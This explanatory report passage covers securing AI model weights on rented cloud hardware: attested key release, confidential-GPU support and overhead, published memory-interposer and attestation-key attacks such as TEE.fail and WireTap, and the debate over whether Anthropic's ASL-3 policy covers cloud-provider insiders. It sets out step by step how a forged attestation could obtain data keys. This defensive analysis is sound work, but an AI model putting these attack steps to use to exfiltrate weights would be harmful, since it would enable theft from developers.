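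The setup in the last row is available in practice. Kolga and Lo announced results from tests by NCC Group, a security assessment firm, of Confidential Space with Intel TDX, Intel's verifier and a third-party key manager. An insider could still defeat this setup by extracting an attestation key from a chip, but that requires physical access.

### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a version of this arrangement for prompts. In Model Vault Encrypted, a customer rents a dedicated copy of a model that runs in a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. Cohere operates the service on a cloud provider's hardware, and neither Cohere nor the cloud provider is meant to be able to read what the customer sends. The August 2026 copy of Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes the service as a beta.

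The customer runs a small program, the proxy, which acts as the key manager in the five-step protocol. It checks the machine's evidence and sends nothing if the check fails. If the check passes, the proxy encrypts the prompt, rather than a data key, to the machine's public key, so load balancers and the host carry only ciphertext.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways to do the check:

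- On AMD machines, which run on Azure, the proxy sends a nonce and examines the evidence itself. It checks AMD's certificates directly but relies on an NVIDIA service to compare the GPU's measurements with approved values.
- On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy verifies Intel's signature on the token.

The AMD route depends on fewer outsiders, but it leaves a weaker record than Intel's token, which an auditor can verify. Cohere's *Compliance* points out that a temporary key inside the customer's own proxy signs the AMD result, so an auditor cannot verify it later.

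The checks are only partly independent of Cohere, although Cohere describes them as independent. The proxy compares measurements with a policy that Cohere publishes, and on the AMD route it installs each new policy after verifying that the signature comes from Cohere's release process. An insider who could push a release could therefore approve altered software. However, the release would appear in a public log, and Cohere says its code is open source and that anyone can rebuild it to confirm the measurements. Secretly substituting software would be much riskier for the insider than at a provider that keeps its approved values private. It isn't clear how complete the published code is. In September 2026, Kerner reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere still planned to open-source the full serving stack.

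Cohere's *Security Model* promises confidentiality for prompts and responses, but not for a customer's model weights. An AI developer could use the same design for weights by having the proxy send D instead of a prompt. The service is also small. Every model it offers runs on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Cohere's *Supported Models*, which lists Cohere's own specialised models and open models from families such as Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS.

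### Which accelerators have a confidential mode

Large models need many accelerators, and cloud support for confidential computing on them is still limited. The table covers Google's public machine types up to September 2026, AWS's Trainium chips, and an independent test of NVIDIA's B200.

| Accelerator | Support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Google Cloud, with Intel TDX | One GPU per machine |
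| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | Google Cloud, with AMD SEV, generally available since August 2026 | One GPU per machine |
| NVIDIA B200 | Tested with eight GPUs in one machine and Intel TDX | Not among Google's public confidential machine types |
| Google TPU | Google's own Private AI Compute service | Customers cannot attach TPUs to confidential machines |
| AWS Trainium | AWS attests the machine's software | No apparent equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode |

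Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* adds that confidential GPU machines cannot form clusters for work that spans several machines. A model with 1 terabyte of weights would need 13 H100s just to hold them, so Google's single-GPU confidential machines could not serve it. Eight B200s would have enough memory, with about 1,460 gigabytes usable between them, so the obstacle is what Google rents out rather than what NVIDIA's hardware can do.

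Google provides at least one partner with a hardware combination missing from the public list. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes a platform for Apple's Private Cloud Compute that combines Intel TDX with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple and Google also built an open-source host stack for it so that outsiders can inspect the software beneath the confidential machine.

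For its own TPUs, Google relies on a hardened platform that nobody can log in to. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) calls the platform's protection "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, such as a confidential machine). Google's Titan chip anchors the attestation, and an internal Google service checks it against internal reference values. Google publishes hashes of the programs it runs and commissioned an outside audit. At launch, however, it had only promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, and until it does, it is another provider approving its own platform.

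AWS encrypts the main memory of its newer machines but says it relies on the Nitro System to keep its operators out. A customer with model weights on Trainium gets evidence of which software started, and AWS's assurance about everything beneath that software.

### What confidential mode costs

Two 2026 studies measured very different slowdowns on confidential machines. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared ordinary and confidential machines on Google Cloud. In confidential mode, total output fell by 15 percent with Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and by 17.5 percent with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. The wait for the first token rose by 22 and 28 percent, respectively. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so a developer who tests only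 under light load could rent too few machines.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that well-configured B200s lost only 1 to 3 percent of their performance. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential AI services, but they also report unfavourable results. Standard serving software lost 30 to 40 percent in some configurations, and training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 percent.

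They attribute the slowdown to communication rather than calculation, and in particular to the encrypted channel through which the processor sends the GPU its instructions. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer. A simulated step of text generation with 181 separate instructions took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one instruction, the difference shrank to 4 percent. In training, the bottleneck is instead the constant exchange of encrypted results between GPUs.

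The gap between the two studies suggests that a developer who is willing to tune the software could make the overhead small for serving, though not for training. It doesn't show how much better Blackwell is than Hopper, because the studies used different chips, models and software.

Encryption barely slows loading. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted link to each GPU. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a terabyte at that rate, the transfer takes less than 13 seconds.

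### Approved code with a flaw or a back door

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If the developer approves a model server with a bug that lets a remote user read its memory, the hardware will attest to it correctly and the key manager will release D. An insider who knows about the bug can then extract the weights through the network like any other attacker. A back door planted by one of the developer's own engineers would also pass attestation.

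The developer therefore needs to know what software an approved measurement represents. Reproducible builds help because an outsider can compile the published source and check that it gives the same hash. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* instead has the parties agree on signed programs and measured builds, normally without showing each other their source code. It reserves source review and outside audits for the most demanding deployments. The extra review seems justified for a frontier model's weights.

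### Updates and old versions

Every update changes the measurements, so the developer must approve the new values before the new software can get a key. Removing the old values matters just as much. If the developer fixes a serious bug but leaves the earlier version on the approved list, a host administrator can start that version, obtain a genuine report and key, and exploit the bug.

A policy needs fewer changes if it approves a signer instead of an exact program. One of Microsoft's example policies for Intel SGX checks who signed the enclave's software. Updates then work immediately, but anyone who obtains the signing key can write a program that passes. For weights, a list of exact measurements is safer, and the developer can require two people to change the list.

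The hardware's firmware needs updates too. Google Cloud's *Release notes* report vulnerabilities in Intel TDX firmware in February and August 2026 and one affecting AMD SEV-SNP machines in April. A key manager can require a minimum firmware version, but if it does so before the provider has installed the fix, every model server that restarts will fail to load. Cohere's policy enforces a minimum version on AMD machines but treats out-of-date firmware on Intel machines as a warning to review.

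The Weight Custody Manifest, from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, is one attempt to standardise these rules. It puts the conditions for releasing the key in a file beside the encrypted model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* argues that release decisions have to survive software updates and expired authorisations. The format is at an early stage. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

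### What the program sends out

A confidential machine doesn't prevent its own software from sending data elsewhere. Logs, crash reports, monitoring data and the model's answers leave the protected memory, and each could carry secrets, by accident or by design. Google's Private AI Compute blocks outgoing data by default and permits specific exceptions. NVIDIA recommends agreeing on network paths and logging rules before releasing any key. A developer can put such restrictions in the measured software, so changing them changes the measurements.

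Limiting outgoing data would slow down theft of the weights themselves. At 1 megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than 11 days. But the 500 data keys in the earlier terabyte example would fit in a single crash report, and an insider who already has the encrypted files could use them to decrypt the weights. The program should therefore erase each data key as soon as it has decrypted the file, and the developer should turn off crash reports at least until loading has finished.

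## TEE.fail and other attacks that need physical access

Attested key release depends on the attestation key, a secret that a processor uses to sign its reports and that should never leave the machine. In September and October 2025, researchers in three projects used cheap hardware to extract secrets from protected server memory. In two of the projects, they recovered attestation keys, which let an ordinary machine pass as a protected one.

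### Three attacks on server memory

All three projects used an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier researchers put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Companies that relied on these processors often argued that attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
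|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue University | Georgia Tech, Purdue University, Synkhronix |
| Hardware cost | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4, the same older generation | DDR5, the current generation |
| Processors | Intel with SGX, AMD with SEV | Intel with SGX | Intel with SGX or TDX, AMD Zen 5 with SEV-SNP |
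| Access | The server's motherboard | The server's memory, plus control of the processor's cache | The server's memory, plus control of the host's operating system |
| What they recovered | Data from protected memory | An SGX attestation key | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential machine |

According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM affect its third-generation Xeon processors, while TEE.fail extends WireTap to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. The fifth-generation machine that Chuang and colleagues tested had the status "UpToDate", so a customer who insisted on the latest firmware would still have accepted it.

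WireTap took about 45 minutes to extract the key, according to Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers then used forged reports to obtain the encryption keys of two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, and could decrypt contract data across both.

### How repeated ciphertext gives secrets away

The processors in all three projects use deterministic memory encryption. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, and the encryption key has not changed, the ciphertext is the same both times:

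Monday, address 4,096: "approve" → 7C1E92

Tuesday, address 4,096: "approve" → 7C1E92

When a program on the server version of Intel's SGX writes the same data to the same memory address twice, the ciphertext is identical, so an attacker who knows the first value can recognize the second without the key. Intel's older SGX for personal computers mixed in a value that changed with every write, so the two ciphertexts differed. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The server version also lacks the older version's protection against replay, in which an attacker puts old ciphertext back and the processor accepts it.

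TEE.fail used the repetition to recover a signing key. To sign a message, a program picks a random number, k, that must stay secret, and processes it a few bits at a time using a table. If the program processes two bits at a time, the table has four entries, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. An observer who can recognise each entry's ciphertext can see which entry the program uses at each step. If it uses the third entry, for example, those two bits are 10. After enough steps, the observer has all of k.

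The private key follows by simple arithmetic. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, and anyone can compute the message's hash, h. In a toy example with r = 5, s = 13, h = 4 and a leaked k of 3, the private key is

(s × k − h) ÷ r = (13 × 3 − 4) ÷ 5 = 7

Real signatures use the same formula but keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large number. Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature to extract the key.

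Battering RAM changes what the processor reads rather than only observing it. It makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected memory through an address that should not lead there. Intel and AMD had already issued fixes for BadRAM, a related 2024 attack by the same team, but KU Leuven says those fixes left the underlying hardware weakness in place.

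### From a stolen attestation key to a customer's weights

Suppose an AI developer keeps the root key R in its own key manager, which releases data keys only to confidential machines running approved software. A thief has copied the encrypted weights E_D(F) and the encrypted data key E_R(D) from the provider's storage, and also has an attestation key from a genuine Intel server.

The thief contacts the key manager from an ordinary computer and receives a nonce. The thief then writes a false report containing the nonce, the approved measurements and the thief's own public key, and signs it with the stolen attestation key. Because the signature is valid and the nonce and measurements are correct, the key manager decrypts E_R(D) and returns D encrypted to the thief's public key. Every check works as the developer intended, and the log records a normal release.

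Also checking the graphics processor (GPU) might not stop such an attack. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while running the work without any protection.

Nobody has reported stealing a developer's weights this way, but each part of the method has worked against something similar. The thief needs a network route to the key manager and any login it requires. A developer can make the theft harder for an outsider by accepting requests only from a private network inside the provider's cloud, but the provider's staff run that network.

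If the key manager accepts any up-to-date Intel server, the thief can buy one and extract its attestation key at home. A member of the storage staff, who could otherwise copy only ciphertext, might then be able to decrypt the weights without touching a rack in the data centre, so bag searches and iris scanners there would not prevent the theft.

### Vendors' threat models and data-centre security

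Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as a flaw it has to fix. Intel's notice says TEE.fail does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. SecurityWeek reported that, after Battering RAM, Intel also pointed customers to a memory-encryption feature on some Xeon processors as additional protection and urged them to secure their machines physically.

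Chip vendors have long excluded physical attacks and say so openly in their technical documents, but companies that build on the chips have been less careful. A list republished by Wombatech (2025) includes an Anthropic post saying that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks" and a statement by Meta that the technology protects against "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are meant to protect against. That is fair criticism of the marketing, because customers who bought confidential computing to keep out the company that owns the servers did not get what it promised.

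The main argument for the exclusion is that cloud servers stand in guarded buildings. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that machines in a provider's data centre resist these attacks better, because nobody can mount them without installing a board. Providers try to prevent this with badge readers, equipment bans and time-limited entry. The argument works against burglars and against the anonymous operators who run many blockchain servers. But the customer must still trust the provider's physical security, which confidential computing was supposed to make less important.

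### An insider who works on the servers

According to KU Leuven, data-centre maintenance staff are among those who could carry out Battering RAM, and the attack leaves no trace. Technicians who replace memory modules have an ordinary reason to open a server and handle the parts an interposer connects to.

They would still face several obstacles:

- **Software access.** For TEE.fail, the attacker also has to modify the host's operating system. In a large provider, that usually takes a host administrator's permissions, so a technician would need an accomplice or a way into the host's software.
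- **Equipment.** TEE.fail needs measuring instruments as well as the board. Battering RAM's board is small and would be easier to carry past a guard.
- **Downtime.** Fitting anything into a memory slot normally means switching the server off. This erases weights already in memory, so the technician has to wait for the next load, and the provider can compare the outage with its repair records.

An insider who takes the risk gains more from an attestation key than from a single memory dump, because they can use the key afterwards from anywhere. Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as taking three minutes once the hardware is in place, so the insider needs one undisturbed repair visit, perhaps on a server that holds nothing valuable. These attacks are probably beyond most individual technicians, but not beyond a technician and an administrator who work together, or one employee with help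 from a foreign intelligence service.

### GPU memory and Azure Managed HSM

None of the three projects read a model's weights from a GPU's own memory. TEE.fail did defeat the attestation for NVIDIA's confidential mode, which could let an attacker trick a developer into sending weights to an unprotected machine.

Jain and colleagues confirm that NVIDIA's confidential mode does not encrypt a data-centre GPU's memory. That memory is difficult to probe because its chips are mounted in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer.

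Software attacks have already read model weights from less protected GPUs. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, to gain access to all of a workstation GPU's memory. Copying all of it took more than 10 seconds, which was too slow to catch an encryption key that existed for less than a millisecond. But a language model's weights stay in memory, and the attack leaked them from a running server. The attacker already had a program on the same GPU, which an outsider would not normally have on a confidential machine with its own GPU.

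Weights are more exposed in the host's main memory, which is encrypted in a confidential machine and which they can pass through before they reach the GPU. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext.

Azure Managed HSM is another possible target because its service software runs in SGX enclaves, but nobody has publicly shown that these attacks affect it. The three projects attacked SGX itself and other applications built on it. The service's exposure depends partly on which processors Microsoft uses, because the server versions of SGX lack the older PC version's resistance to this type of attack.

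If Managed HSM runs on affected processors, an insider might extract the credentials that an enclave uses to operate the customer's HSM partition. The insider might also use a forged attestation to make a surviving enclave send its secrets to a fake replacement, unless Microsoft checks replacements against a list of its own machines. The attacks do not expose the root keys, which are in separate HSM hardware, but they weaken Microsoft's claim that physical access would not help its staff.

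### Related attacks without physical access

Deterministic encryption can also help a host administrator without physical access to attack a confidential machine. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) showed that a hypervisor could make AMD SEV-SNP move the machine's encrypted memory to addresses the hypervisor chose. The hardware re-encrypts the data at each new address, and the hypervisor can compare the results with ciphertext of known data. The researchers used these comparisons to recover encryption keys and users' passwords. AMD's Zen 5 processors can block attacks of this kind by hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor. An interposer can still capture the ciphertext, which is how TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a Zen 5 machine.

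An attack on an older generation of AMD processors is more serious for attested key release. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP.

AMD derives each attestation key from the seed by hashing it repeatedly, and newer firmware gets a value that has gone through fewer hashes. In simplified form, with S for the seed and v for a firmware version between 0 and 255, the value is

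K_v = H(H(…H(S)…)), with 255 − v hashes

Someone who steals the value for version 10 can hash it to get version 9, but cannot reverse a hash to get version 11. Updating the firmware should therefore restore trust after a theft, unless the thief has S, which is enough to compute the value for every past and future version.

Shen and Qin started with a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the chip's security processor, which AMD had disclosed in 2021. They exploited the way this code decrypts firmware to load and run their own. Because the chip's fuses lacked write protection, they could then extract the seed and forge reports for any firmware version. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to change its firmware, which a remote management controller can provide. A host administrator at a cloud provider may have both, and could sign false reports as one of the provider's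 servers.

The researchers told AMD about the first step in January 2026 and about the seed extraction in April. In May, AMD published a security brief on the first step. New firmware cannot make a stolen seed secret again. The safest policy for model weights is to refuse Milan processors, which a key manager can do because the attestation report identifies the processor type.

### Checking who owns the machine

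Fixing the interposer attacks requires new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update, and they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In September 2026, Sakurai also judged it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because the stronger encryption in older SGX had slowed the processor.

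The available defence is to check whose machine produced an attestation report. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in the report or in the manufacturer's certificate. With Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs a server signs its own certificate containing this identifier, and the key manager checks that the identifiers match before releasing any keys. An attacker who extracted the attestation key from a second-hand server would have a valid key but no matching certificate from the organisation. The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

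Several other schemes do similar work:

- **Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements** are signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, published a draft format in July. It covers only Intel processors.
- **AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key** lets a registered cloud provider's machines sign reports with a key that identifies the provider. On Milan, Shen and Qin's attack probably undermines this too, because the chip receives the key over a channel protected by the attestation key they can derive.
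- **The Proof of Cloud Alliance** keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Adding a machine can require members to inspect it in person, and a majority has to approve the entry.

These checks would stop the storage employee with a server at home, so a developer who relies on attested release should use one of them where the provider supports it. They do not stop someone who extracts a key from a server on the approved list. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines and leaves that risk to the organisation's physical security. The provider also decides which machines to endorse, so an employee who controlled the provider's certificate key could endorse their own server.

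If the provider discovers a theft, it can revoke one machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. This helps only if the developer's key manager checks the revocation list.

### France's cybersecurity agency on hostile providers

In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, dated 1 October 2025, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concluded that confidential computing is "not secure enough" to protect data against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. TEE.fail became public about four weeks later.

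Besides physical access, ANSSI points out that researchers have repeatedly circumvented these protections over ten years, and that cloud providers often put their own firmware inside a customer's confidential machine, where the customer can't review it. ANSSI adds that importing a key does not remove the need to trust the provider, so customers who don't trust it need a separate key service that checks attestation.

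The agency still recommends confidential virtual machines as an additional layer because they make it harder for an administrator to read memory directly. It advises customers who fear targeted attacks by the provider itself to choose a provider they trust or use their own physically guarded hardware.

An AI developer that rents thousands of accelerators may have no practical way to move them all to its own building. ANSSI also suggests confidential computing on dedicated hardware, so that no other customers share the machine. But if that hardware stays in the provider's data centre, the same technicians still repair it.

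## The dispute over Claude's weights at cloud providers

ANSSI's advice to choose a trusted provider is hard to follow when the provider is also a competitor. Anthropic offers its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement probably broke a security promise. Two people at Anthropic disagreed, and much of the exchange was about whether a cloud provider's employees count as insiders.

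### The promise and the argument

Anthropic made the promise in its voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy requires safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

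In the policy's first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In version 2.2, it still committed to restricting both if it couldn't show that it met the standard.

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned in four steps:

1. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, and it listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it had in mind.
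2. Customers can use Claude in many regions of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so many of those companies' ordinary data centres must hold copies of the weights.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies backed a theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter entry logs, or redirect the traffic that sets up a new model server so that the weights went to a different machine.
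4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights "without too much difficulty".

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He didn't call the arrangement particularly reckless, but argued that Anthropic should honor its published commitments.

Habryka inferred the second step from where Anthropic sells Claude. Anthropic has since confirmed in its February 2026 Risk Report that it serves its main models through all three companies' platforms. The third step includes a guess that Anthropic has no cameras or tamper-proof entry logs of its own in these buildings. In a postscript, Habryka added that Microsoft's data centres had a worse reputation for security than the other two companies', so less capable attackers might succeed there. Habryka was "really not confident" of this.

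The policy has an exception that might cover the providers. It excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks using previously unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that a team with physical access wouldn't need such attacks, and that a list including Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten. But Anthropic defined the exception by a group's capabilities, not its methods, and Amazon and Google are among the best-resourced technology companies in the world. This exception might have been Anthropic's best defence, but its staff relied on a different one.

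### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models and that "cloud environments are no different". Clinton agreed that an exception for the cloud would have been a violation, but said Anthropic had not made one.

Habryka then asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with its executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that a policy change of 14 May 2025 dealt with the concern. Clinton's two answers are compatible, but neither amounts to a claim that the weights are safe from a hostile provider. Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere without designing them to stop such a provider.

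In May, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the weapons risk at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, are more likely than theft to lead to such use.

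Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, told Habryka that the change put the scenario outside the policy. At this level of capability, Karnofsky was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and theft by a cloud provider would add little to that risk. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was anywhere near its current capabilities.

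Habryka also thought an attempt was unlikely. Habryka guessed it was "like 50% likely" that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the work, and put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at "something like 6%". The 6% figure is for attempting to steal any competitor's weights, including Anthropic's, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

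On Twitter, Habryka sketched how the incentive could grow. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing a rival's weights raised its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points. The expected gain would be

30% × 10% = 3% of the company's value

If the chance of getting caught were 10 percent, stealing Claude's weights would be profitable only if getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30 percent of its value. A critic replied that a calculation about share prices leaves out that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could put executives in prison. Habryka pointed out that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite huge consequences and apparently with less to gain.

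### Who counts as an insider

In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as an insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The definition did not specify whose employees could be insiders, and three readings came up in the discussion. The numbers in the table are Habryka's estimates.

| Who is a sophisticated insider | Number of people | Must ASL-3 stop a provider's technician who steals weights on an executive's orders? |
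|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems | 50 to 100 | Yes |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the systems | 2,000 to 3,000 | No |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights | No estimate, but Karnofsky expected most to be at Anthropic | Yes, unless the technician has that authorisation |

Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors, and reported that none of the 5 to 15 people consulted had read the policy differently. Karnofsky preferred a broader meaning, citing a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka estimated about a 75 percent chance that a neutral third party would side with the narrower reading.

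Habryka objected that the broader meaning would include thousands of people. Karnofsky replied that it was meant to cover only people with authorised access to the weights, but he didn't know why the footnote referred to systems instead, "even after asking around".

This clarification weakened Anthropic's defence. A technician who repairs servers can access the machines but presumably isn't authorised to access the weights. On Karnofsky's reading, that technician isn't a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic had promised protection against them after all, as Habryka argued in reply. Karnofsky had guessed in the same comment as the clarification that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but was "not personally confident of that".

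The text of version 2.2 supports Habryka's position. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers. Its explanation of the May change refers to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which doesn't fit thousands of people at three other companies. Anthropic also required itself to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

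Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Habryka suggested three ways to clarify it, in order of preference: adding an explicit exception for major computing providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it.

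### Whether a provider could take the weights

Even if Habryka is right about the wording, Anthropic broke its promise only if a provider's team could extract the weights. One commenter replied that physical access to a server does not give access to its data. The commenter cited AWS's Nitro System, which is meant to shut out AWS's own operators. The commenter also cited a review in which NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims.

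That is good evidence against theft by one technician. In Habryka's scenario, though, the company's own leadership approves the theft. AWS designs the Nitro System and decides what software it runs, so a team with enough internal support could change the system instead of breaking into it. A review of the existing design can't rule out such a change.

Habryka's evidence that extraction would be easy is also indirect. Part of it is an Anthropic paper on how to run models confidentially, which recommends many measures that data centres do not normally use. Anthropic may have recommended them because its providers lack them, but a company can also recommend measures it already has. The attacks on server memory published that autumn, such as TEE.fail, show that someone with physical access can defeat hardware protections, but the researchers did not attack a machine serving Claude.

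A cloud provider acting as an organisation could probably extract the weights, but a single employee probably could not. The technical work may be possible "without too much difficulty", but keeping it secret would be harder. Executives, engineers and technicians would all have to take part in a crime against a major customer, and any of them could report it.

### Which keys would matter

In this scenario, who holds the root key makes little difference while Claude is running, because the weights are already in the accelerators' memory. With an imported key or a dedicated HSM, the team could also read the stored copies through the provider's storage service. An external key would let Anthropic refuse suspicious requests for those copies, and adding client-side encryption would prevent the storage service from decrypting them at all. Either way, the team could wait until the weights were legitimately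 loaded onto a server and copy them from there.

Of the methods Habryka describes, attested key release would help most against redirecting the set-up of a new server to another machine. If Anthropic's own key manager required a report signed by the chip's manufacturer, an ordinary substitute machine would not receive the data keys. The team could get around this by extracting an attestation key from one of the provider's servers. Checking who owns the server wouldn't stop this, because the provider does own it.

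Attested release would also give less protection to any copies of Claude on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, because those chips appear to offer cloud customers no equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode.

### The controls Anthropic has made public

In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes ten controls that protect the weights. Several are aimed at stolen credentials or a rogue employee of its own:

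- A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights.
- Staff log in with hardware security keys, from devices that Anthropic manages and has approved.
- Accounts with special privileges in the cloud have to log in again every hour.

Anthropic (2026) also lists plans from October 2024 to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and to set traps with fake weights.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive cloud environments, so that copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice. It blocks its systems from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks. These controls are useful against hackers but much weaker against a hostile provider, because the provider runs the network and at least some of the software that enforces them.

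The ten controls do not include customer-held keys, confidential computing or attestation. Anthropic may still use them, since it presents the list as its notable controls and withholds some details for public safety. Clinton also declined to discuss specific partnerships. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic has any technical protection against the companies that host its models.

The Risk Report also does not settle the dispute over wording. Anthropic still says it protects against corporate espionage but not against sophisticated insiders. Its definition of these insiders is almost unchanged and still does not specify whose employees they are, although Karnofsky had told Habryka that the next version should be clearer.

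### RAND's security levels and the current policy

Developers need a shared scale to compare security promises, and the usual one comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five levels according to the attackers a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
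| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations |

ASL-3 is similar to SL3, but since May 2025 it has excluded the insiders with the best opportunity to steal weights. RAND also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and using confidential computing to protect the weights while they are in use. The first recommendation is hard to follow for a developer that sells its model in dozens of cloud regions, which makes the second more important.

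Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons.

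For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". "Other insiders" could include a cloud provider's staff, but the measures that follow restrict the developer's own employees and contractors, up to its chief executive.

Anthropic adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If such a regime covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, a developer could meet the recommendation without defending against Habryka's scenario. Habryka had proposed a similar exception for computing providers, but this one would depend on a regime that does not yet exist.

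Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks, and believes that no frontier developer can yet protect its weights against them. It also expects protecting its weights to get harder as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security is at different stages of maturity.
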